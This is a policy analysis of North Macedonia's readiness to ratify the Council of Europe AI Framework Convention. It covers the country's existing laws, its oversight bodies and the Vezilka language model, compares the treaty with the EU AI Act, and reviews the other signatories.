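A pilot project for the emergency number 112 matters more for human rights. It uses AI to transcribe and translate calls in real time, analyse them and recommend what to do. A mistranslated address could delay an ambulance, so the Convention would call for testing and monitoring such a system. The auditors said the project needed a data protection impact assessment (a written study of the risks to people's privacy) and that public bodies did not yet carry out such assessments systematically. A shortage of money and the lack of a legal and technical framework have held back the system's full introduction.

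At a hearing in the Assembly on 16 February 2026, Minister of Digital Transformation Stefan Andonovski said that his ministry was already using various AI models and that they had made work faster without job cuts. MIA's report of the hearing does not name the models or the tasks they were used for. According to the State Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dragana Bojkovska, a member of parliament, said the Assembly also used some AI tools.

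Both accounts can be true, because the auditors followed projects that a state fund had paid for, while the minister was talking about tools his staff use at work. An employee can start using a ready-made chatbot without a project or a public tender, so a register limited to funded projects would miss such uses.

Other countries share some of these weaknesses. Every country in the EUROSAI project reported a shortage of AI experts, and only about half had published guidelines on AI. North Macedonia ranked 77th of 174 countries in the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness, according to the State Audit Office. Its 5G network reaches almost 97% of the population, but the auditors found no recent supercomputers or reliable data centres. Andonovski has said construction of a national data centre near Skopje could begin in 2027.

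### Vezilka and the Macedonian language model

The government's main AI project is a national centre called Vezilka ("embroiderer"), launched on 24 June 2026. The Faculty of Computer Science and Engineering at Ss. Cyril and Methodius University in Skopje runs it with the Ministry of Digital Transformation. According to BTA's *Skopje Launches National AI Center Project* (2026), the project will last three years and cost about €6.2 million. The EU is granting €3.1 million, and the Macedonian state is paying the rest.

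Other reports give slightly different totals. MIA's *Macedonia gets national AI center "Vezilka"* (2025) put the value at close to €6 million when Andonovski announced the centre, and the news site Press24 (2026) put it at over €5.5 million. By any of these figures, Vezilka costs about as much as the audit's 48 projects combined.

Vezilka is linked to Pharos, a larger AI centre in Greece, through which Macedonian institutions, companies and researchers will have access to European supercomputers and data. This partly addresses the auditors' complaint about equipment. The project covers healthcare, energy, public administration, agriculture, and language and culture. Its first priority is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that works in Macedonian. Andonovski told the February hearing that such a model would process Macedonian texts and contexts more precisely.

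The ministry wants to introduce the model in the public sector. Press24 reported in November 2026 that the plan was to train employees before putting the model into use. That order fits the Convention's emphasis on digital skills, but training staff does not replace testing the model.

If the plan succeeds, public institutions will both build and use the model, so they could hardly blame a foreign supplier for missing records or poor test results. They would also have to consider people who do not use Macedonian. Albanian is the first language of roughly a quarter of the population, but BTA and MIA mention only Macedonian in describing the project. If an office used the model to summarise citizens' letters, and it summarised those written in Albanian less accurately, the office would have an equal-treatment problem even if the model performed very well overall. Testing the model in both languages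 before introducing it would reveal this at little cost.

### The laws that already apply

Four general laws matter most. The Law on Personal Data Protection took effect in February 2020 and closely follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Brown (2025), in *Aligning North Macedonia’s AI Policy with the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Institute in Skopje, identifies the articles most relevant to AI:

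- Article 4 covers automated processing of personal data and defines profiling, which means using such data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
- Article 9 requires fair and transparent processing and accurate data.
- Articles 17 and 18 give people a right to meaningful information about automated decisions, including the logic behind them and their consequences.
- Article 66 allows the Personal Data Protection Agency to demand information and to access personal data.

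Brown argues that the law can apply to AI only by analogy. This seems too pessimistic for systems that use personal data. Scoring benefit claimants for fraud is profiling, and Brown accepts that the definition of profiling applies directly to many uses of AI. The law is much less useful against harms that involve little personal data. For example, a government chatbot that gave everyone the same wrong advice about a deadline could cost people money.

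North Macedonia's data protection law, like the GDPR, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An office could argue that this right does not apply once an inspector has read the file. Article 14 of the Convention also covers decisions that AI "substantially informed", so to comply, North Macedonia would probably need to give people a wider right to information than the law clearly provides.

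The Law on Prevention and Protection against Discrimination, which the Assembly passed in 2020, applies to public bodies and companies. It prohibits treating people worse because of characteristics such as ethnicity or language. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without a good reason. Once a claimant has made discrimination seem likely, the other side has to disprove it. This helps people who cannot inspect an AI system, but they still need some facts to make the initial case. The law does not require an office to compare a system's error rates between groups.

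The Law on General Administrative Procedure (2015) requires an authority to establish the facts, hear the person concerned and give reasons for its decision. A benefits office would be unlikely to meet these requirements just by citing an AI system's score. But authorities usually choose which files to inspect before they make a formal decision, so an unfair selection may be difficult to challenge.

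Finally, the Law on Free Access to Public Information (2019) lets anyone request information that public bodies hold, with exceptions such as personal data and classified material. A journalist could ask a ministry for its contract with an AI supplier or for the results of tests on the system. The law covers only existing information, so a ministry that had never tested the system would not have to test it to answer the request.

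The wrongly flagged mother in the hypothetical welfare office could use all four laws today. She could ask which data the office used, demand reasons for the loss of her payments, appeal, and file a discrimination complaint. A campaign group could request the error rates. But the existing laws do little to make the office collect the evidence she needs.

### Who enforces these laws, and who could oversee AI

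The Personal Data Protection Agency enforces the data protection law. The Commission for Prevention and Protection against Discrimination handles discrimination complaints, and a separate agency protects the right to public information. People can appeal administrative decisions and then challenge them in the Administrative Court. The Ombudsman investigates complaints that public bodies have violated citizens' rights.

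Most of what is known about their capacity to deal with AI concerns the data protection agency. Brown, citing the agency's annual reports and the European Commission, says it has too few staff and too little money, and lacks technical infrastructure. The state auditors also found that the agency had too little capacity for supervision and took no part in preparing laws for particular sectors. With these resources, it cannot check many AI projects, however broad its legal powers are.

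In its response to the audit, the Personal Data Protection Agency (2025) called for formal impact assessments, technical and organisational safeguards, accountability and transparency in AI projects. The data protection law already requires several of these, at least for risky uses of personal data, so here the country needs better enforcement more than new legal provisions.

The country would also need an independent overseer under Article 26 of the Convention. According to EUROSAI's overview, all the countries in the project reported having a dedicated body responsible for AI oversight. The Macedonian summary does not name one, and Brown writes that the country still has to designate an authority. The accounts may differ because officials could have understood a "responsible" body to include a ministry in charge of AI policy.

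The Ministry of Digital Transformation would be a poor choice for this role. It uses AI models, is a partner in Vezilka and is leading work on the strategy, so it would be judging its own projects.

Brown suggests either giving the data protection agency a wider role or creating a new AI body with experts from several fields. A new body could cover every kind of harm from the start, but it would have to compete for specialists, and Brown notes that the country loses many of its digital professionals to better-funded jobs abroad. The data protection agency already has legal powers to investigate and knows how public offices handle data. But it covers only personal data, and taking on AI without more staff could weaken its existing work.

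Other institutions could take on parts of the task:

- The Ombudsman has the broadest human rights role of these bodies. It deals with public authorities, so it would not cover a private bank or employer, and it relies largely on recommendations.
- The anti-discrimination commission can deal with both public bodies and companies, but only on questions of equality.
- The State Audit Office has already examined AI across the public sector and is independent of the ministries. It reviews how public bodies perform and does not decide individual complaints.

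The most practical arrangement is probably to make the data protection agency the lead overseer and require the other three to cooperate with it. For this to work, the Assembly would have to fund technical staff for the agency and extend its powers to AI systems that do not use personal data, since naming it in the ratification law would not be enough.

### The draft strategy and the planned law

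The innovation fund and the government started preparing a national AI strategy in 2021, but the work produced no results for several years. In Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), lawyers from the firm Schoenherr reported growing demand for the country to at least adopt ethical guidelines in the meantime, as neighbouring Serbia had done.

The government first included AI in a broader plan. MIA's *Minister Andonovski promotes National ICT Development Strategy "SMART/MK2030"* (2025) describes a digital strategy with an action plan and four pillars, one of which is AI. Andonovski said that over 300 experts, institutions, business associations, civil society groups and others helped prepare it. MIA reported that the ministry set up a working group of academics for the separate AI strategy.

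On 17 September 2026 Andonovski said that the working group would discuss a draft of the strategy the next day. The ministry would then publish it on ENER, the government's online consultation portal, and hold several public debates. He expected the government to adopt the strategy by the end of the year. The television station Sitel (2026) quoted him calling it a short document with many concrete tasks for institutions.

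In Sitel's fuller quotation, the minister said that "perhaps" one activity under the strategy would be to pass a law on the use of AI, and that the ministry was considering it. He said the law would not regulate the production or creation of AI, and would deal mainly with its correct, ethical and principled use. The newspaper Večer (2026) was less cautious and announced in its headline that the country was getting such a law.

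The draft was slightly delayed. On 14 October Andonovski told a business conference that he expected to publish it the following week, according to Večer. He said the strategy would also cover resilience against people who misuse AI, starting with the knowledge and skills to recognise attacks. By the end of the month, the news site Faktor (2026) was reporting that the draft included a legal framework for the use of AI and conditions meant to attract data centres and foreign technology companies.

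There are no known public reports that the government has adopted the strategy. The September and October news reports do not mention the Convention, so it is unclear whether the ministry also intends the planned law to implement the treaty. The Ministry of Justice signed the treaty and promised the pre-ratification analysis, while the Ministry of Digital Transformation is preparing the strategy. If the two ministries do not coordinate, the Assembly could pass an AI law in 2027 and then have to amend it before ratification.

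A law that covered only the use of AI would leave out design and development, which the Convention also covers. It could require a hospital to supervise a diagnostic program, but it would not require the Macedonian company that built the program to record how it chose the training data.

The gap may be smaller in practice than it looks, because Macedonian offices probably buy or subscribe to many AI tools made by foreign developers, whom a national law on production could not easily reach. A law on use could put indirect pressure on those developers by requiring offices to obtain test results and records from suppliers before signing a contract. The gap is harder to excuse for Vezilka, a language model that a public university is developing in the country with state money. The government could close it by making proper documentation and testing a condition of the project's funding.

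### Where the existing law falls short

The table compares the Convention's main duties with current Macedonian law. "Covered" means a suitable legal rule exists, even if enforcement is weak. The last column shows which assessments are supported by a published source and which are the author's own reading.

| Duty under the Convention | Existing Macedonian law | Assessment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
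| Protect privacy and personal data (Article 11) | Data protection law, close to the GDPR | Covered | Brown; EUROSAI on weak application |
| Equality and non-discrimination (Article 10) | Ban on direct and indirect discrimination, but no duty to compare error rates | Partly covered | Author's reading |
| Transparency and notice (Articles 8 and 15(2)) | Rights to information about automated decisions and to public documents, but no general duty to disclose the use of AI | Partly covered | Author's reading, drawing on Brown |
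| Remedies (Article 14) | Appeals, courts and complaints to specialised bodies, but no specific duty to keep records on AI systems | Partly covered | Author's reading |
| Risk management throughout the lifecycle (Article 16) | Impact assessments for personal data only | Mostly missing | Author's reading, drawing on Brown |
| Assess the need for bans or moratoriums (Article 16(4)) | No known procedure | Missing | Author's reading |
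| Independent oversight (Article 26) | Bodies for data, discrimination and public information, none for AI as a whole | Partly covered | Brown on the lack of an AI authority; otherwise author's reading |

The largest gap is in risk management. An impact assessment under the data protection law could form part of what Article 16 requires, but it would not cover a system that used no personal data. The assessment would also need to cover effects on equality, access to justice and democratic processes, as well as privacy.

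Brown recommends a separate AI law, because amending the data protection law would leave out matters such as classifying systems by risk. It would require an assessment of effects on fundamental rights before anyone used a high-risk system, along with technical documentation, human oversight and reports of serious incidents. It would also set penalties and give people ways to obtain redress. Brown designed these provisions to match the EU's AI Act, and many of them would also help North Macedonia meet Articles 14 to 16 of the Convention.

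The ethical guidelines that lawyers have called for would be quicker to introduce. They could, for example, set out when officials should not put citizens' data into a chatbot, but an office could ignore them. According to the State Audit Office, participants in the February hearing called for a national strategy and clear legislation, and warned that using AI without a suitable legal framework and prepared institutions could create more risks than benefits.

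The government could make some changes without the Assembly. It could instruct ministries to list the AI systems they use, name an official responsible for each, and tell people in decision letters when a system has played a part. It could also require tests before an office expands a system such as the 112 pilot. The Assembly would have to pass legislation to give the overseer new powers, put duties on private companies and create rights that people can enforce in court.

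Civil society could help decide which systems need the strictest rules. Brown criticised North Macedonia in 2025 for having no framework for consulting different groups on AI policy, and pointed to the Netherlands, where officials had consulted industry and civil society on guidelines and prohibited practices. The debates planned for the strategy could improve on this. They would be more useful if the government first published a list of its AI systems, because groups such as patients' associations and Albanian-language organisations cannot comment on systems they don't know about.

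## How does the treaty fit with the EU's AI Act and the country's bid to join the EU?

North Macedonia has signed the Convention and may ratify it when it is ready. As a candidate for EU membership, it must bring its law into line with EU law, including the AI Act, by the time it joins. The two texts overlap so much that one well-drafted Macedonian law could implement both, but simply copying the AI Act would leave parts of the Convention uncovered.

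The AI Act already applies to some Macedonian companies, because it covers firms outside the EU that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results that people use there. A Skopje company that sells software for ranking job applicants to an employer in Vienna has to follow the Act for that product, whatever happens in the accession talks. A Macedonian ministry that uses the same software within North Macedonia does not have to follow the Act.

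### The accession talks in late 2026

The EU negotiates with candidate countries in six clusters of policy areas. By November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had compared Macedonian law with EU law in all six and presented the results to the member governments, according to extracts from its *North Macedonia Report 2026* in Večer. Negotiations on the clusters had not begun.

North Macedonia must amend its constitution before the EU opens the first cluster of membership talks, which covers fundamentals such as the courts and public administration, MIA reported in 2025. The amendments would add Bulgarians and other communities to the constitution, according to Novinite's *Latest EU Report Urges North Macedonia to Recognize Bulgarians in Constitution* (2025). They need a two-thirds majority, or 80 of the Assembly's 120 votes.

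The Commission's 2026 report found no progress on the amendments, according to Republika English's *EU report finds progress in various areas* (2026). Prime Minister Hristijan Mickoski said the next day that the government's position had not changed. SkopjeDiem's *PM Mickoski and EU Ambassador Rokas Address 2026 EC Progress Report* (2026) reported his argument that enlargement should depend on criteria and results, not on bilateral disputes. In the same round of reports, the Commission proposed accession roadmaps for Albania, Montenegro, Moldova and Ukraine, according to The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026). It did not propose one for North Macedonia. It is therefore unclear when the AI Act will bind the country.

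The Commission rated digital policy more favourably in Chapter 10 of its report. Andonovski, the digital minister, said that the grade had risen from "limited progress" in 2021–2024 to "some progress" in 2025 and "good progress" in 2026. In the statement that Večer quoted, he credited more electronic services, better data exchange between institutions, stronger cybersecurity, and new laws and strategies in line with European standards, but did not mention AI legislation. A country can earn a good grade for electronic services without having any rules on AI, so the grade is weak evidence of readiness for the AI Act. The same report found only limited progress on the judiciary and fundamental rights, which anyone harmed by an AI system would depend on.

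The EU can reward North Macedonia for particular changes in digital policy while its membership talks are stuck. On 6 December 2026 the digital ministry announced €18 million from the EU's Growth Plan for the Western Balkans, after the Commission accepted reforms in cybersecurity and electronic document management, according to Republika English's *Macedonia will get 18 million EUR from the EU for digital transformation* (2026). Neither reform was about AI, but the EU could in principle reward an AI law in the same way.

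### How the AI Act works

The AI Act is mainly a product safety law. It places duties directly on "providers", who develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market or into service under their own name, and on "deployers", who use them in their work. Either can be a company or a public authority. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans certain practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school (except for medical or safety reasons) and building facial recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet indiscriminately.
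- **High risk.** Providers and deployers must meet detailed requirements. This level covers AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits, policing and asylum.
- **Transparency risk.** People must learn that they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- **Minimal risk.** The Act adds almost no duties for systems such as spam filters.

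The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots. Their developers must document the models and publish a summary of the training data, with lighter duties for some open-source models. If Vezilka's Macedonian language model were released on the EU market, these rules could apply to it before North Macedonia joined the EU.

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. In 2026 the EU postponed the requirements through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Ukrainian business site Ekonomichna Pravda reported the agreement to move them to December 2027.

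| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Systems on the market before the high-risk requirements take effect are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

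There is little experience of enforcing the AI Act so far. By the end of August 2026, the Commission's AI Office had not penalised any company, although it could demand information and in some cases access to models, according to *Ligji evropian për AI hyn në fazën e zbatimit* (2026), a report by the Skopje television station Alsat.

### The two texts compared

| | The Convention | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
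| Whom it binds | States and the EU, once they are Parties | Companies and public authorities directly, including some outside the EU |
| How it sorts risks | No fixed levels; each Party makes its measures stricter as harm becomes more severe or likely | Four levels, with a list of high-risk uses |
| What it bans | Nothing; each Party assesses whether bans are needed | A list of practices |
| How authorities enforce it | National oversight bodies, reports to other Parties, no fines | National authorities and the AI Office, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices |
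| Security and defence | A Party may leave out national security; defence is outside | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are outside |
| Research | Systems not yet available for use are outside, unless testing could interfere with rights | Systems made only for scientific research are outside, as is most work before a product's release, but not tests in real-world conditions |

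The first row of the table matters most for someone in Skopje. If a bank broke the AI Act in an EU country, the national authority could act against it. Under the Convention, a Macedonian authority could do so only if national law gave it a rule to apply.

The treaty and the AI Act are most alike in their exemptions. Under either, a security service could avoid the assessments that ordinary police would need, so joining the EU would do little to close that gap.

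### The welfare office under the AI Act

Suppose North Macedonia were in the EU and, in 2028, the invented welfare office introduced its fraud-checking system, which has a higher error rate for minority-language speakers.

The office would first have to work out whether the system was high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The office might argue that its system only chooses which files to inspect. That argument would be hard to defend if payments stopped as soon as a flag appeared, as they did for the mother of two.

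The office could not use the exception in Article 6(3) of the Act, because scoring claimants for fraud is profiling. The article takes a listed system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task, but never if it profiles people.

The supplier would then have to manage the system's risks, examine its data for bias, test its accuracy and write technical documentation. It would also have to design the system so that it kept logs and a person could supervise it. If the office had built the system itself, the office would have these duties. Before first using the system, the office would have to assess the likely effects on fundamental rights and register the use in an EU database. Afterwards it would have to monitor the system, have trained people supervise it and keep the logs for at least six months.

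The Act would keep the mother better informed than a law that merely copied Articles 14 and 15 of the Convention. It requires deployers to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, so the office could not send her a letter saying only that someone was checking her claim. She could also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision, and complain to the authority that supervises AI products.

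The Act also sets no limit on how much error rates can differ between groups, and it doesn't entitle her to see those rates. The supervising authority could order the supplier to correct the system, but she would still need an ordinary appeal to get her payments back. The supplier could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, while each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

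If the office had started using the system in 2026, the high-risk requirements might not apply to it until August 2030. The Convention has no such exception for older systems, so once it took effect for North Macedonia, the country would need suitable measures for both existing and new systems.

### Does the lack of risk categories make the Convention weaker?

The Convention has no high-risk category, unlike the AI Act. Stoyanova argues that this reflects the treaty's greater abstraction and does not necessarily make its obligations weaker.

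The treaty's June 2022 draft had rules for systems with significant risks, for uses that states would ban only if nothing else could reduce the risk, and for uses they would ban outright. Negotiators had removed these risk categories by January 2023. Because the talks were confidential, Stoyanova could not establish why.

Her argument rests on how easily a system might leave the AI Act's high-risk category through Article 6(3). Her example is AI that helps officials examine asylum claims. Wrongly rejecting a claim can do great harm, but the test in Article 6(3) is whether the system itself, rather than the final decision, poses a significant risk. Applying that test requires a judgement about cause and effect, for which the Act gives no standard, and a view on what counts as harm to fundamental rights, although human rights law allows proportionate interference with some rights. The exceptions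 for "narrow procedural" and preparatory tasks are also vague. The Convention requires no such classification, because its general duties cover every system that meets its definition and falls within its scope.

Her point holds for some systems. A program that sorts the scanned documents in asylum files might count as a narrow procedural task and so escape the Act's high-risk requirements. If it put a medical report in the wrong file, an applicant could lose the best evidence of torture. The Convention would still require the state to have measures for that risk, even if these were only a simple check and a way to correct mistakes.

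But the exception is narrower than Stoyanova's account suggests. Under the Act, a system on the list is high-risk unless one of the exceptions applies, and a provider who relies on one must document why. The rule on profiling, which she mentions only in a footnote, keeps many of the most worrying systems in the high-risk category, including the welfare office's. She also acknowledges that her comparison leaves out the Act's bans, which are its clearest advantage over the Convention.

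The Convention still requires AI systems to be sorted by risk, because Article 1(2) calls for stricter measures where risks are greater. It leaves the sorting to 46 European states and any others that join, without giving them a common list. North Macedonia could write its own list, with exceptions as vague as those in Article 6(3) of the AI Act. Stoyanova accepts that the problems of causation and proportionality return when lawyers interpret the Convention's duties.

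The explanatory report gives some direction. Stoyanova notes that it lists areas where people are in a weak position relative to those who use AI, including welfare benefits, recruitment, policing and asylum. Much of this list matches Annex III of the AI Act, but inclusion in the report's list creates no specific duties.

Stoyanova is therefore right that the Convention covers some systems that the Act regulates lightly, and a state that took its duties under the Convention seriously could protect people better than the Act does. But the Convention is weaker when a state neglects those duties, because a claimant would have to show that the state's measures as a whole were inadequate, whereas a claimant in an EU country can point to a listed use and a specific duty in the Act.

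### Article 27(2) and what would change on joining

Article 27(2) of the Council of Europe's treaty contains what lawyers call a disconnection clause. Under it, Parties that belong to the EU apply EU rules in their relations with one another on matters the Convention covers. They must do so without prejudice to the Convention's object and purpose, and they apply the Convention in full towards other Parties.

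If North Macedonia were both a Party and an EU member, EU law would govern a disagreement with Croatia over the safety of an AI product, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say. A disagreement with the United Kingdom, if it had ratified, would fall under the Convention, which has no court. The clause would not come up often, because most of the Convention concerns how a state treats people at home. Nor would the clause allow the country to protect its own residents less than the Convention requires.

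The same rule also applies to Parties outside the EU "to the extent that they are bound by" the EU rules. Copying the AI Act voluntarily would not make this rule apply to North Macedonia, because the country could repeal its copy at any time. Until it joined the EU, or made an agreement that bound it to the Act, it would apply the Convention in full towards every other Party.

EU membership would change much more than Article 27(2) suggests. The AI Act is a regulation, so Macedonian courts and companies would have to apply it directly. The Assembly would still need to name supervisory authorities and set penalties, and it would have to repeal most national provisions that repeated or contradicted the Act.

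Joining the EU would also limit the country's freedom to set stricter rules. Article 22 of the Convention lets each Party give people more protection than the treaty requires, whereas the AI Act generally prevents EU members from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless it explicitly allows them. It allows stricter laws on police use of remote biometric identification, and rules that protect workers better. North Macedonia could easily ban fraud scoring in welfare offices before accession, for example, but afterwards the government might have to defend the ban against a supplier that argued it was an unlawful barrier to trade.

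### Would a law modelled on the AI Act be enough?

*Annual insight on EU rule of law 2025*, from the European Policy Institute in Skopje, counts the AI Act among the EU laws that are "both an obligation and an opportunity" for candidate countries. The obligation has no date yet, but a law with the Act's main provisions would have more immediate benefits. It would fill the largest gap in Macedonian law, the lack of risk management for AI in public offices, and give people information they could use to contest decisions. The government is considering a law that would cover only the use of AI, which would do less because many of the Act's duties fall on developers.

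The EU implements the Convention mainly through the AI Act, which supports using the Act as a model. But the EU also relies on other laws, such as those on data protection and equality. North Macedonia would have to check that its equivalents of those laws worked, and copying the Act would not be enough to meet several of the Convention's duties.

The most important difference between the Act and the Convention concerns systems outside the Act's high-risk list. A tool that summarises citizens' letters would probably not be on the list, so the Act would require little or nothing of a municipality even if its tool handled Albanian letters less accurately. The Convention would still call for measures to find and reduce that risk. Public bodies could do a short assessment of every AI system they use, and a fuller one if the answers raised concerns. This would meet the need without burdening small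 companies.

Article 5 of the Convention, on democratic processes, also covers more than the Act. The Act covers deepfakes and lists systems meant to influence elections as high-risk, but it doesn't regulate campaigns in general. According to extracts in Večer, the Commission's 2026 report found that North Macedonia still did too little about election disinformation and foreign manipulation of information. The Commission asked the country to align with a separate EU regulation on political advertising, which would help it both join the EU and meet Article 5.

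If North Macedonia copied the EU's list of bans, its law would at first go further than the Convention requires. But the country would still have to assess whether new uses of AI called for bans. The European Commission regularly reviews the EU's list with the EU in mind, so a Macedonian law would need to make someone responsible for a similar review in North Macedonia.

Mismatched dates could cause the most avoidable problem. The Convention could enter into force as early as 1 April 2027, eight months before the AI Act's requirements for listed high-risk uses begin and more than three years before the deadline for public authorities' older systems. In the meantime, the EU would have to rely on its other laws. If North Macedonia copied the EU's dates and ratified early, it would be in the same position with weaker institutions. The Assembly could require public bodies to start keeping records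 and assessing their systems sooner, since neither task has to wait for the EU's technical standards.

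## Who else has joined the treaty, and who has not?

On 23 October 2026 the Convention had 21 signatories: fifteen Council of Europe members outside the EU, five other states and the EU itself. Only the EU had ratified it. The dates below come from the Dutch Treaty Database, and there are no known reports of a signature or ratification since 23 October.

| Date of signature | Council of Europe members outside the EU | Others | Total |
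|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States | 10 |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | | 11 |
| 11 February 2025 | | Canada, Japan | 13 |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | | 14 |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | | 16 |
| 2 September 2025 | | Uruguay | 17 |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | | 18 |
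| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | | 19 |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | | 21 |

Signatures have slowed. Wahl (2025), in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 countries and the EU as signatories when the Council of Europe marked the treaty's first anniversary with a conference in Madrid. Only four more countries, all Council of Europe members, signed in the following thirteen months.

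Four Council of Europe members outside the EU had not signed: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. None is known to have explained why. Of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations, six had not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. If the EU countries leave the matter to the EU, these ten are the only states that can still sign.

### The Western Balkans

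North Macedonia was the third Western Balkan country to sign, eighteen months after Montenegro and five months after Bosnia and Herzegovina. Albania followed within six weeks. Serbia and Kosovo have not signed. Serbia could sign at any time, but Kosovo cannot sign because it is not a Council of Europe member and took no part in the negotiations.

Only North Macedonia's government is known to have given detailed reasons for signing, which were the guarantees for citizens that Filkov described at the ceremony. CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025) describes the treaty's aims but quotes no Bosnian official. The Council of Europe's notice of Albania's signature contains no statement from the Albanian government. CADE's *Albania signs Council of Europe AI treaty on human rights and democracy* (2026) interprets the signature as support for a shared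 European and international approach to governing AI. All four countries are candidates for EU membership, but neither the Bosnian nor the Albanian announcement mentions this, so calling it the motive would be a guess.

The EU has already ratified the Convention, so if all four also ratified, it would have the five ratifications it needs to enter into force.

### How far the other signatories have got

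The EU signed the convention in 2024 and ratified it twenty months later. In March 2026 the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Despite that title, the EU had already signed, and the vote allowed it to ratify two months later.

Switzerland has published the most detailed plan of any state. Its government, the Federal Council, decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty and signed it the following month. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Office of Communications reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the justice department is drafting a law with the communications and foreign ministries. The law will include rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, and the government plans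 to open a public consultation on it in spring 2027.

That is later than the government first intended. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* gave the end of 2026 as the target for the consultation. After the consultation, the government must revise the draft and both chambers of parliament must pass it. Opponents could then force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. Ratification before 2028 looks unlikely.

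The Swiss government wants general rules only in areas that matter for fundamental rights, and prefers to make other changes sector by sector. It will leave the rest to guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) describes the first two results of this approach: a report on what federal offices are doing about AI in their sectors, and a toolkit that helps associations and companies write their own codes of conduct. The approach fits the view of Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, who said in July that international AI governance was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

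Macedonian officials could learn from how Switzerland prepared its decision. Before February 2025, the Swiss administration compared the Convention and the AI Act with Swiss law, reviewed planned changes in each sector and studied the rules of 20 other countries. It published all three studies. The legal comparison is close to what Filkov promised for North Macedonia, and the Swiss interpretation of the Convention's articles should be useful there even though the domestic law is different.

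**The United Kingdom** signed on the first day but has set no date for ratification. Members of the House of Lords have repeatedly asked about it. Parallel Parliament's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) records a peer asking in March 2025 what the government's plan was. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked when the country would ratify the treaty, recalling that a minister had praised it days earlier for seeking "a clear international baseline".

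Another request for a date came on 23 June 2026. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance* (2026), the minister gave no date but replied that the Convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and left states broad discretion over how to carry it out, including through regulation by sector.

In September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law on AI was "patchy and confused" and that gaps in it would leave some people without redress. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. If the committee is right, Britain would have trouble showing that its existing measures meet the Convention's requirements on remedies, which would make ratification harder.

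The government had two months to respond. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments. In *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had urged the committee to press for faster ratification. A new prime minister took office in July 2026 and gave the minister for AI a seat in Cabinet, so the June answer may change.

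**Norway, Ukraine, Japan and Canada** have no publicly known timetable for ratifying. Norway and Ukraine have made their private-sector declarations, which Japan and Canada still have to do. Ukraine also declared that the Convention would not apply in territory occupied by Russia until Ukraine had regained full control there. It therefore does not have to promise safeguards where its authorities cannot act, which removes one possible obstacle to ratifying during the war.

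### The United States since 2025

The United States signed on 5 September 2024, under President Joe Biden. Donald Trump's administration, in office since January 2025, is not known to have said whether it will seek ratification or abandon the treaty. The country was still listed as a signatory in October 2026.

The United States' general position on international AI rules is clearer. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit's non-binding statement. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to establish centralised control and global governance of AI.

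Neither of them was speaking about the Convention, which creates no central authority and leaves most choices to each state. An administration that wanted to ratify could point this out and use the freedom the treaty gives it over private companies, but there is no sign that the current one wants to. Even a willing president would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so the United States is unlikely to ratify in the next few years.

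### Is two years with one ratification slow?

The AI convention can be compared with two older Council of Europe treaties on technology, the 1981 convention on the automatic processing of personal data and the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime. The latter, often called the Budapest Convention, requires states to outlaw certain computer-related acts and helps their police obtain electronic evidence from one another.

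| | Data protection | Cybercrime | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 28 January 1981 | 23 November 2001 | 5 September 2024 |
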